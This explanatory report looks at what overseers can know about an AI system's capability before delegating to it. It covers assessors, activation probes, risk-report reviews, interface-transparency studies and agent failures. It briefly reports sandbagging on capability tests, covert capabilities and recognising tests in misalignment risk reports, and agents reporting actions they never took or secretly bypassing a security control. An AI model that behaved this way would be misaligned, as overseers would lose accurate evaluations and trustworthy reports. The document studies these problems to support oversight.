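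Getting a model to show its best performance is called *elicitation*, and even a leading developer can do it badly. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi discusses Anthropic's test of whether that model could strategically choose how often to take harmful actions. Anthropic could not be confident in the result because it had elicited too little of the model's ability. Thezvi also recommends scepticism when a model fails a test that it has an incentive to fail. Repeating the test would not expose deliberate failure, known as *sandbagging*, because the model could fail every time for the same reason.

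Some tests produce no figure. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself, but could not.

### Predictors trained on past results

A benchmark score gives every new task the same chance of success, while an *assessor*, a separate predictor trained on test results, gives each task its own. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes an assessor as a model that takes a profile of an AI system and a particular task, and estimates how likely each possible result is. To build one for a single language model, researchers run the model on many tasks, mark each output, and train the predictor to match the marks. *IntroLM* (2026) writes the quantity to estimate as

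P(ℓ = 1 | x)

where x is the prompt, and ℓ is 1 if the model's output is good enough and 0 if it is not. During training, the predictor incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it gives the model a 90 per cent chance, the penalty is 0.11 when the model succeeds and 2.30 when it fails, so training discourages confident mistakes.

An assessor can be as simple as a weighted sum of a task's features, or it can be another language model. In one version in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a language model reads a prompt and predicts whether another, named model will respond correctly, without seeing the response. *PIE* (2025) points out that predicting success before there is any output avoids having to produce one, but is harder than judging a finished output.

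The usual measure of such predictors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a random task the model gets right than to a random task the model gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Assessors can fail badly on tasks unlike those they learned from. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained assessors for six open language models on trivia questions. The assessors' average AUROC was 0.81 on new trivia questions but 0.44 on simple sums, slightly worse than guessing. This is probably because they had learned links between a question's wording and the model's success that did not hold for sums. Overseers are most likely to want forecasts for unfamiliar tasks, where assessors are least reliable.

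### What models say about their own chances

Asking a model how likely it is to succeed needs no training data. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

Forecasts can be far too high on average and still be useful. Suppose a model forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success on every task it will solve and an 80 per cent chance on every task it will fail, and it solves half of the tasks. Its average forecast is 35 points too high, but it ranks every task it will solve above every task it will fail. An overseer with a record of past forecasts and results would learn to accept tasks at 90 and refuse them at 80. Without that record, the overseer would probably accept them all.

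Barkan and colleagues also let models choose whether to take on tasks when failure was penalised. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chance of success, but those estimates were too high, so they chose badly. For example, if a success gains one point and a failure loses one, a model should accept any task it has more than a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model that puts its chance at 70 per cent when it is really 40 expects to gain 0.4 points per task, but loses 0.2 on average. After seeing their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, while others did not improve.

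Working on a task does not necessarily make a model's forecast more accurate. In multi-step agent tasks, several leading models of 2025 became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did no better than others and sometimes did worse. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found large errors even after agents had finished. In the most extreme case, a Gemini agent's predictions implied a success rate of 77 per cent, but it had succeeded on 22 per cent of the tasks. Agents tended to be best calibrated when told to look for bugs in the finished work, but they were still overconfident.

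The problem remains when models are asked about a whole type of task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of a task, were a comparatively unreliable guide to how well they would perform.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent state its confidence at every step of a task and trained that confidence to match whether the whole attempt eventually succeeded. Earlier methods trained it to match whether the current step was right. On recorded runs of a small model in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Training the agent while it acted in one of these environments reduced the typical gap between its stated confidence and its actual success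 rate from 0.42 to below 0.12.

This signal is available during a run, so it is more useful for deciding whether to stop an agent than whether to start it. But forecasts at early steps also improved, so an overseer could let the agent take a few harmless steps before deciding.

### Reading the model before it answers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that works on these numbers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built theirs as follows:

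1. The model reads a question, and the researchers record its activations at the last token, before it writes anything.
2. The model answers, and the researchers mark the answer right or wrong.
3. After many questions, they average the activations for the questions the model got right, and separately for those it got wrong.
4. For a new question, they record the activations again and measure which average they lie closer to, along the line that joins the two.

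The formula for the last step is

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

where h is the list of activations for the new question, w is the average for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, and μ is the midpoint between them.

Real lists have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the average is (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones, then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with activations (4, 2) scores 1.7, on the side of the right answers. One with activations (2, 0) scores −1.1, on the side of the wrong ones. These scores rank questions, but converting them to probabilities takes more marked answers.

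The researchers chose the best layer for each model, usually between the middle and the end. They then trained the probe and the assessors on trivia questions and tested them on other subjects. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Assessor | Model's stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
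| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The assessor was slightly better on trivia, but the probe transferred much better to most other subjects. The probe gave robust results with 160 marked answers, and did as well with 2,560 as with the full set of more than 48,000. Stated confidence was usually close to useless. The one exception was the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, on simple sums, where stated confidence reached 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

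None of the methods could predict success on word problems, which take several steps of reasoning. The probe failed on them because it had been trained on other kinds of question; probes trained and tested on the same kind gave decent results on every set. The directions learned from the smaller sets were mostly unrelated to each other, which suggests that some of them reflected peculiarities of the questions rather than a general signal of whether the model would answer correctly. An overseer therefore can't assume that a probe that works for one kind of task will work for another.

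*LLMs Encode Their Failures* trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. In mathematics, most of the linear probes for the smaller models reached an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.85. In programming, some reached 0.90, but much of that came from the wording of the problems. For the model with the best result, a probe scored 0.91, while a predictor using only word frequencies scored 0.86.

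The signal, measured by AUROC, weakened when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer on mathematics problems. The model answered each problem five times and gave its most common answer.

| Reasoning setting | Problems solved (%) | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

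A plausible explanation is that more of what decides the outcome happens after the model has read the question. The non-linear probe, a small neural network, recovered most of the drop at the high setting, which suggests some of the signal was still there in a more complicated form. But as reasoning increased, the same kind of probe got much worse at predicting the model's success rate over several tries, with its correlation falling from 0.44 to 0.11.

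The exact figures in the table are unreliable because they average three tests, one of which has only 30 problems. At the high setting the model got two of those 30 problems wrong, so a third of the AUROC figure depends on how the probe ranked two failures. The decline is probably real, because it also appeared on nearly 3,000 competition problems, where the linear probe's correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Predictions from word frequencies got worse too, so part of the reason may be that the few remaining failures are hard for any method to predict.

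Even imperfect forecasts can save money. The same study used probes to send each problem to one of five models or reasoning settings, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On one mathematics benchmark, this routing matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's high setting at about 70 per cent lower cost. A bad choice on the benchmark means a wrong answer to a practice problem, but an overseer who has to prevent a harmful action would need much more reliable forecasts.

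A probe works only after someone loads the model and has it read the task, so it does not reveal the capability of an idle model. People must also have already run the model on similar tasks and graded the results. Using the probe requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models do not normally provide. For an agent's task, the opening instruction may contain little information about the obstacles the agent will meet an hour later.

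### When low risk depends on limited capability

A developer can argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it is well behaved, because safeguards would stop it, or because it is not capable enough. Much of the evidence for the last argument comes from tests the model failed, so it matters that a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey about the use of Opus 4.6 inside the company. METR (2026) reviewed the claim and objected that the survey's sample was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's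 conclusion.

METR agreed in the end because of evidence that became available after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do such research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. The absence of such reports is stronger evidence than one failed test, since many people had tried the model with different prompts and tools. But that evidence could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

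The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, covered more capable models. The first claim in its argument about misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers did not intend, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". The report lists, among other limitations, that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

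In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's report was enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

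If overseers think a model is safe mainly because its capability is limited, they need to repeat that judgment whenever someone gives the model better tools or more computing power, and for every new model. The safety margin may already be narrow in some areas. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research and development.

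## Can an interface show what an idle system could do?

An interface can make a running system easier to judge, or it can give the overseer evidence about an idle one. The informative sound in the juice plant, which Gao and Lee represented by a lower b1, helped operators judge the automation only while it was running. Mode-dependent automation becomes mode-independent only if the overseer keeps receiving evidence about its capability while it is idle.

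Most research on displays concerns running systems, and it often uses the term *automation transparency*. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) defines this as the principle that people should be able to observe a system's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects directly in the interface. But an interface can show a capability only if it has information about that capability.

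*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) sorts the information that helps people accept or reject an AI's recommendation into seven kinds. Four depend on the system having produced an output: the system's confidence, its reasoning, the inputs that influenced the output, and the changes in those inputs that would have altered it. An interface can show at least some forms of the other three without any output: similar past cases, success rates on those cases, and uncertainty, such as whether the present situation resembles the training data.

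Designers have at least five ways to give an overseer evidence about an idle system.

| Method | What the overseer learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Showing what the system would have done | Its decisions on present cases, but often not their results | Running it in the background, and another display to watch |
| Scheduled trial runs | Its real performance at the time of the trial | Time, and harm if the trial fails |
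| Demonstrations | Its behaviour in a few selected cases | Finding cases that represent the rest |
| Stated limits | What its designers know about where it fails | Little, but people may forget or ignore them |
| Live readiness display | An estimate of how well it would do now | Building the estimate and keeping it accurate |

### Showing what the system would have done

A pump controller can keep reading its instruments and calculating pump rates while a person sets the actual rates. If the interface shows both, the controller's calculated rate becomes a kind of advice that the operator can see without relying on it. The plan an AI agent shows before acting is similar.

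A display of an idle controller's decisions doesn't show what they would have led to. If the operator chooses a rate of 40 and the controller would have chosen 55, nobody finds out what 55 would have done. The operator's choices also affect what the controller has to deal with next. For example, if the controller would have turned the heater down at ten o'clock but the operator waits five minutes, the controller's later proposals are for a hotter tank than it would have produced itself, and they may look drastic for that reason alone. An accurate simulation of the plant could show how the controller's own run would have gone. Forecasts of events that the overseer's decisions can't affect don't have this problem, because the outcome shows whether the forecast was right.

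Seeing the proposals can also make the overseer's own work worse. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians treated patients less accurately when they saw wrong AI predictions than when they had no AI, even though they made every decision themselves. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people over-relied on an AI less if they had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. An interface could likewise reveal the controller's proposal only after the operator has acted, so that the operator still gets the evidence but it can't influence that decision.

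### Running the system on a schedule

A trial run shows how a system actually performs, which is why hospitals regularly start their backup generators. But a failed trial can spoil a batch or hurt someone, so people tend to run trials when conditions are easy. For example, a system that fails mostly in fog will look excellent if all its trials are on clear days.

Evidence from a trial also becomes less reliable over time. If a working system has a 1 per cent chance of breaking each day, it has a 93 per cent chance of still working a week after a successful trial, but only a 74 per cent chance after 30 days. The overseer therefore has to weigh the burden of frequent trials against the risk of relying on an outdated one.

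One trial is also a small sample. If the better of two versions of a system wins on 70 per cent of tasks, a single random task will favour the worse version 30 per cent of the time. Taking the majority result from five random tasks reduces this to 16 per cent.

### Choosing between an old and an updated agent

When someone updates a system, its record describes the old version, and the overseer has to judge the new one before using it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested which demonstrations help people do this. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280 of them.

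Participants trained an agent to move around a grid. It gained 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The software then replaced the agent with whichever of several similar, pre-trained agents agreed most with their corrections so far. These agents had been trained with different preferences, so the replacement could be worse.

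| Group | Participants | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions on a randomly drawn board |
| Largest difference | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

The same-board group saw what the new agent would have done in a situation they already knew, while the random-board group saw something like a short trial run. The researchers warned everyone who saw a demonstration that updates could make the agent worse, then let them choose between the old version and the new one. In the control group, every update took effect automatically.

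The largest-difference group was best at choosing the version with the higher average score over 18 boards. Its advantage was greatest when the update had not improved that average. In those cases, it chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for the same-board group. When the update had improved the average, the two groups did about equally well.

People who saw the same board again were the best at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. When an update was an improvement, they judged it correctly 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent in the largest-difference group. But they wrongly assumed that an improvement on that board meant an improvement elsewhere. In the control group, 74 per cent of updates raised the score on the corrected board but only 65 per cent raised the average, so at least 9 per cent helped on that board without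 helping overall.

The same-board group also rated its demonstrations highest for showing how feedback had changed the agent, with an average of 5.06 compared with 4.55 in the largest-difference group. A designer who asks overseers which display they find most informative could therefore choose one that leaves them worse at rejecting bad updates.

After the five rounds, participants chose whether to play one more game themselves or let the final agent play it, for a bonus that depended on the score. The largest-difference group chose the agent most often. Its lead was significant over the random-board group (p = 0.02) but not over the same-board group (p = 0.07) or the control group (p = 0.08), even on one-sided tests.

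The largest-difference group also had more reason to delegate, because its final agents scored 9.77 points on average, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the control group, which had no chance to reject bad updates. Only in the largest-difference group did people who delegated have better agents than those who played the game themselves. This is better evidence of calibration than how much they delegated, because it suggests that they could tell whether their agent was good.

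The statistical tests of correct choices seem to treat every choice as independent, although each person made several, so those results are less certain than they look. Still, a gap of 30 points on bad updates is large. It is less clear whether the method would work outside a simple game, because the possible situations are much harder to list there.

Chosen demonstrations can mislead. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the eighteenth, it improves the average by about 0.4 points, but the board with the largest difference shows only the loss. Someone who has to prevent rare disasters may want to see that board. If it were the only board shown, though, someone who wants the best average would wrongly reject the update. A developer who wants to sell the update could pick the board with the largest gain. Overseers can allow for this if they know how the developer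 chose the demonstration. They should also see the average, which is easy to provide because the developer already needs scores for both versions on many boards to find the largest difference.

### Telling people the limits in advance

A developer can, with almost no effort, state a system's limits before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues tested whether this helps lay people judge an AI that looks for skin cancer. Their 418 British participants each rated 15 predictions. For each prediction, they saw a picture of the skin, the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas of skin that had influenced the prediction.

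One group saw no examples before starting. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction.

The information made little difference. Participants who learned about the limitation rated individual predictions differently from those who saw no examples, but the effect was small and inconsistent across measures. The two groups' overall trust in the system did not differ once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for prior trust in AI. Confident and unconfident examples had the same effect. Participants' ratings also did not get closer to the AI's actual performance over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers did not reveal the true diagnoses.

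Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told. The set of cases, of which there were five, explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the AI's actual performance, and the introductory information added about 3 per cent. But the AI's accuracy differed between sets, so people who rated every prediction 70, whatever they saw, would have been close to its accuracy in some sets and far from it in others. The trust ratings themselves are a fairer comparison. The set of cases explained 6.4 per cent of their variation, and the introductory information another 5.4 per cent.

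Information given in advance can have more effect when it tells people how to interpret a system's advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants tried to avoid collisions between ships in a simulation. Those who learned beforehand which features of the situation the decision aid used followed its advice more and performed better. In the skin cancer study, by contrast, participants could do little about the aid's weakness because nothing told them which pictures a small change would affect.

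### Showing how well the system would do now

A live readiness display would estimate how likely a system is to succeed if the overseer engaged it now. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Beyond Predictions*, asking 272 people to guess whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI that was right in 80 per cent of cases helped all but one group.

The researchers trained a decision tree on the AI's past successes and mistakes to estimate where the AI would fail. The tree grouped similar people together, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5 per cent.

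| What participants saw | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0 |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0 |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6 |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5 |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5 |

Copying every prediction would have scored 80 per cent, so even the best group gained only 2.5 points by also using its own judgment. People who learned only that the AI was 80 per cent accurate followed it more than those who saw the bare prediction, but hardly did better. This supports the objection that more information can raise trust without improving judgment. A figure that is the same for every case gives people no reason to trust the AI more in one case than another. Cancro and colleagues likewise point out that the user of an AI with 99 per cent accuracy in tests still doesn't know whether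 the present case is the one in a hundred that it gets wrong.

Figures that changed from case to case helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, but only when the figures were right. The AI made eight errors in the 40 main cases, which Behzad and colleagues chose so that four errors came with a low confidence or accuracy figure and four with a misleadingly high one. People who saw either kind of figure were less likely than those without it to follow the AI when the figure was low, and more likely to follow it when the figure was high. The decision tree itself distinguished the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

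The tree is an assessor of the kind described in the previous section. It needs only the facts of the case, so an interface could show its estimate before the AI makes a prediction. But these participants always saw the prediction too, and the estimate may help less without it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), additional information improved performance only when the system also gave a recommendation. A readiness figure may therefore work best when shown alongside what the system would have done.

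*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which people got information about an automated assistant's readiness before deciding whether to use it. Participants had to find a target in an aerial image. They could get a hint from the assistant, which answered at once but was right 70 per cent of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. Before choosing, they could see how many sensors the assistant's data came from, how old the data were, or both.

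Lebiere and colleagues modelled users as remembering what the display showed, what they chose and how it turned out, and judging new cases by similar old ones. They warn that an attacker could make the automation worse without changing the display. A worn sensor could have the same effect. Users who keep relying on the automation will run into failures that contradict the display, but an overseer of an idle system won't, and may believe a wrong readiness figure until they need the system. The overseer would therefore need occasional trial runs to check the display as well as the system.

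### What people read into a missing prediction

An interface can also use a readiness estimate to determine what it shows. In *selective prediction*, an AI withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the person. Designers often assume that people will then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure.

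Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For these six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. About 11 per cent of the withheld predictions were correct. The table covers only decisions on conditions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

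| | Correct decisions (%) | Needed treatments not given (%) | Unneeded treatments given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| Prediction shown | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| Prediction withheld | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed ones. Clinicians still failed to treat 11 more of every 100 conditions that needed treatment than they did when working without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that for these patients, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

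Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Before their first case with AI, they had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative, but missed treatments still rose. Or the conditions the AI did report may have come to mind more easily, leading clinicians to overlook the others. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. However, those who had used one were also older, and more of them were physicians.

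The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change from that baseline. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, which the researchers formed at random. In that comparison, there were fewer unneeded treatments when the AI withheld its predictions, but no fewer missed treatments.

The result suggests that a partly filled display could mislead overseers of an idle system. If an interface shows readiness for three functions and leaves a fourth blank, an overseer may take the blank to mean that nothing is wrong, or that the function would not work. A label such as "not tested since Monday" is harder to misread, though the clinicians' tick box suggests that clear wording may not be enough. Showing nothing at all may cause less trouble. Jabbour and colleagues cite earlier work by Bondi and colleagues in which the AI showed either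 all of its output or none, and withholding the output reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

### Does transparency help on average?

According to Rajabiyazdi (2023), transparency aims to support understanding, calibrate trust, improve the joint performance of people and automation, and increase *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Narrative reviews tend to report that transparency improves performance and situation awareness without adding workload, though the results vary with the task and the type of system. In Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis, however, ten studies together did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency could have no effect, or it could help in some settings and hurt in others.

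Experiments with individual displays suggest that the effect of transparency depends on the setting. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles used automated advice faster and more accurately, and felt their workload was lighter, when the system was more transparent. Telling them to slow down and check whenever their trust was inappropriate did not help. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency helped people use automation more accurately only if they were good at controlling their attention.

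Studies of AI advice also disagree about which information helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence significantly improved how well people's reliance on it matched its correctness, while written explanations had no significant effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. It also cites research in which plausible but incorrect explanations manipulated people's trust, so an explanation can mislead someone who is unable to check it.

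An extra display also takes attention from the overseer's own task, which matters most when they are doing by hand what the idle system would otherwise do. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators respond to warning lights, tune radios, track a target and manage fuel, all at once. Automation could take over any of these tasks. In half the sessions, a panel showed the aviators' estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would suggest or impose a change.

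The panel increased a combined measure of workload and did not significantly increase trust. With the panel, scores for understanding the situation fell from 0.70 to 0.57 when the system imposed changes, and from 0.85 to 0.82 when the aviators decided. But the evidence against the panel is mixed. The aviators' own ratings of workload averaged about 61 out of 100 with and without it. Vogl and colleagues write in their summary that aviators predicted future events better without the panel, but their table of averages shows the opposite, with scores of 0.21 and 0.36 without it and 0.72 and 0.54 with it.

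Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such information only in certain phases or on request. However, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that operators who could set the level of transparency themselves used automation no more accurately than those with a fixed level. An overseer who has given up on a system may also never ask for the information, even though such overseers need it most.

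### Whether calibration is the right aim

Some researchers think the goal should be to build systems that respond to people and can work out conflicting goals with them, rather than to match people's trust to a system's capability. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that capable, interactive AI no longer fits the older model of a machine doing a well-defined task under a human supervisor. When a system can adapt to what its user wants, its past success rate on fixed tasks is a weaker predictor of how well the two will work together.

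Some evidence suggests that adapting to people helps. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled studies of automation that shifts work between people and machines as conditions change, and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. But responsiveness is harder to measure than a success rate. In *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) were still testing whether it could serve as a common measure of trust.

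A wrong belief about a system's capability does less harm when the system is responsive. If overseers can correct or stop a system within seconds, they can reasonably try it without knowing much about it, and the trial gives them new evidence. This doesn't help when the first mistake does the damage. Overseers also can't observe a system's responsiveness while it is idle, because it can respond to people only while it is running.

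## What can the overseer of an AI agent know before handing over a task?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or sending messages. *Delegation* means handing it a task. Agents also gather information, analyse it and make decisions, but people delegate to them mainly for action implementation, the last of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four types of automation. A traveller who books a flight by hand learns nothing about how an agent would have booked it. The part of an agent that acts is therefore mode-dependent automation, like the pump controller.

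Unlike the controller, an agent can write out a plan before it acts. The plan has no effect on the world, so the overseer can read it and still decide to do the task by hand. How much the overseer learns from it about the agent's capability depends on whether the overseer can tell a good plan from a bad one and whether the agent then follows it.

### Why an agent is harder to know than a pump

A pump controller does one job with the same equipment every day. Slides from UT Austin describe a coding agent as three layers of software. The model chooses the next step. A program around the model, called the *harness*, checks that step against its rules and passes it to a tool. The operating system or an online service then carries it out within the user's permissions.

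Each layer can change separately, so capability is a property of the combination. Three models, three levels of computing effort and five tools that can each be on or off give 288 combinations. Many will do equally well on a given task, but an overseer who has tried four doesn't know which. Changing the effort alone can affect performance, as the mathematics results for GPT-OSS-20B showed.

An agent can also change between uses because the company that runs it has updated the model or the harness. The overseer's experience is then with the old version, and few overseers see the two versions side by side, as the participants in the grid experiment did.

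Checking an agent's results can also take as long as doing the work, whereas a pump's flow rate can be read from a gauge. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems that carry out parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83 per cent of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent. Where only the code is available, a reviewer can read the program but may be unable to repeat the run behind a claimed result.

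### Before handover

Suppose someone is thinking of having an agent arrange a week in Japan, with a list of sights to visit and a limit on hotel prices. Before the agent starts, they can look at its test results, ask it what it can do, read what other people say about it, or go by their own experience.

An agent can be wrong about its own tools. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, describe a user whose agent said it couldn't send email although it was connected to an email account. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find accounts of agents that had handled a task in a way the user did not expect. They left out cases where an agent simply wasn't able to do the task. The remaining 6,623 failures fell into 23 kinds, of which these were the most common:

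| What the agent did | Share of reported failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0 |
| Departed from the agreed plan or expected course | 11.5 |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3 |

The complaints show that agents' reputations go out of date. Over the 18 months, the share about agents ignoring instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent, while the share about wasted time and resources rose. These figures don't show how often agents fail, because they are shares of complaints.

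Overseers' experience is a worse guide than it seems, because they recall little of it unprompted. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and the answers covered 14 of 23 kinds of failure. When the same people read short scenarios, at least one of them reported having experienced each kind. How often people mentioned a kind of failure unprompted was unrelated to how many had experienced it. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it before being asked.

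The users also rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had not, and they were more willing to delegate again. Learning how to deal with the failure may explain some of this difference. But people can report only the failures they noticed. A user whose agent had secretly bypassed a security control would have counted as not having experienced that failure, so the experienced group probably leaves out many of the worst cases.

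An overseer may also have high trust in a tool overall but little evidence of how well it handles one aspect of a task. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes this among developers, who trust coding assistants despite having little evidence of how competent the assistants are at security.

Whether people delegate a task or do it themselves may depend more on the person than on the task. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, had 73 students complete 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. Fifty of them could ask an AI assistant to do the work. Those fifty sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting something, about the same when only looking something up, and 0.25 when updating something. These differences could be due to chance. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use of the assistant,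 and use varied widely even among those told to rely on it as much as possible.

The number of messages is a rough measure of delegation, since a careful user might send more of them. The researchers had also built the website for the experiment, so a wrong deletion had no consequences for the students. Still, the result resembles what Gao and Lee represent as an operator's initial preference, which the operator has before seeing any evidence about the system. Dizon and colleagues suggest that a general tendency to trust machines explains the result, but they did not measure that tendency.

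The students in *Assistant or Actor?* trusted their agent least with email, and high stakes alone do not explain why. They trusted it almost as much to check a graded assignment for submission, the task with the highest stakes, as to plan a schedule. The agent sent the email to a professor without first showing it to the students. All 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task, and 15 wanted better previews. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

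### Reading the plan

A plan gives the overseer something specific to judge. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans, using 248 participants and six everyday tasks, one of them involving a week in Japan. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws.

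Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows the results for the 63 who could do neither.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan (%) | Correct result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89 | 0 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79 | 78 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90 | 44 |
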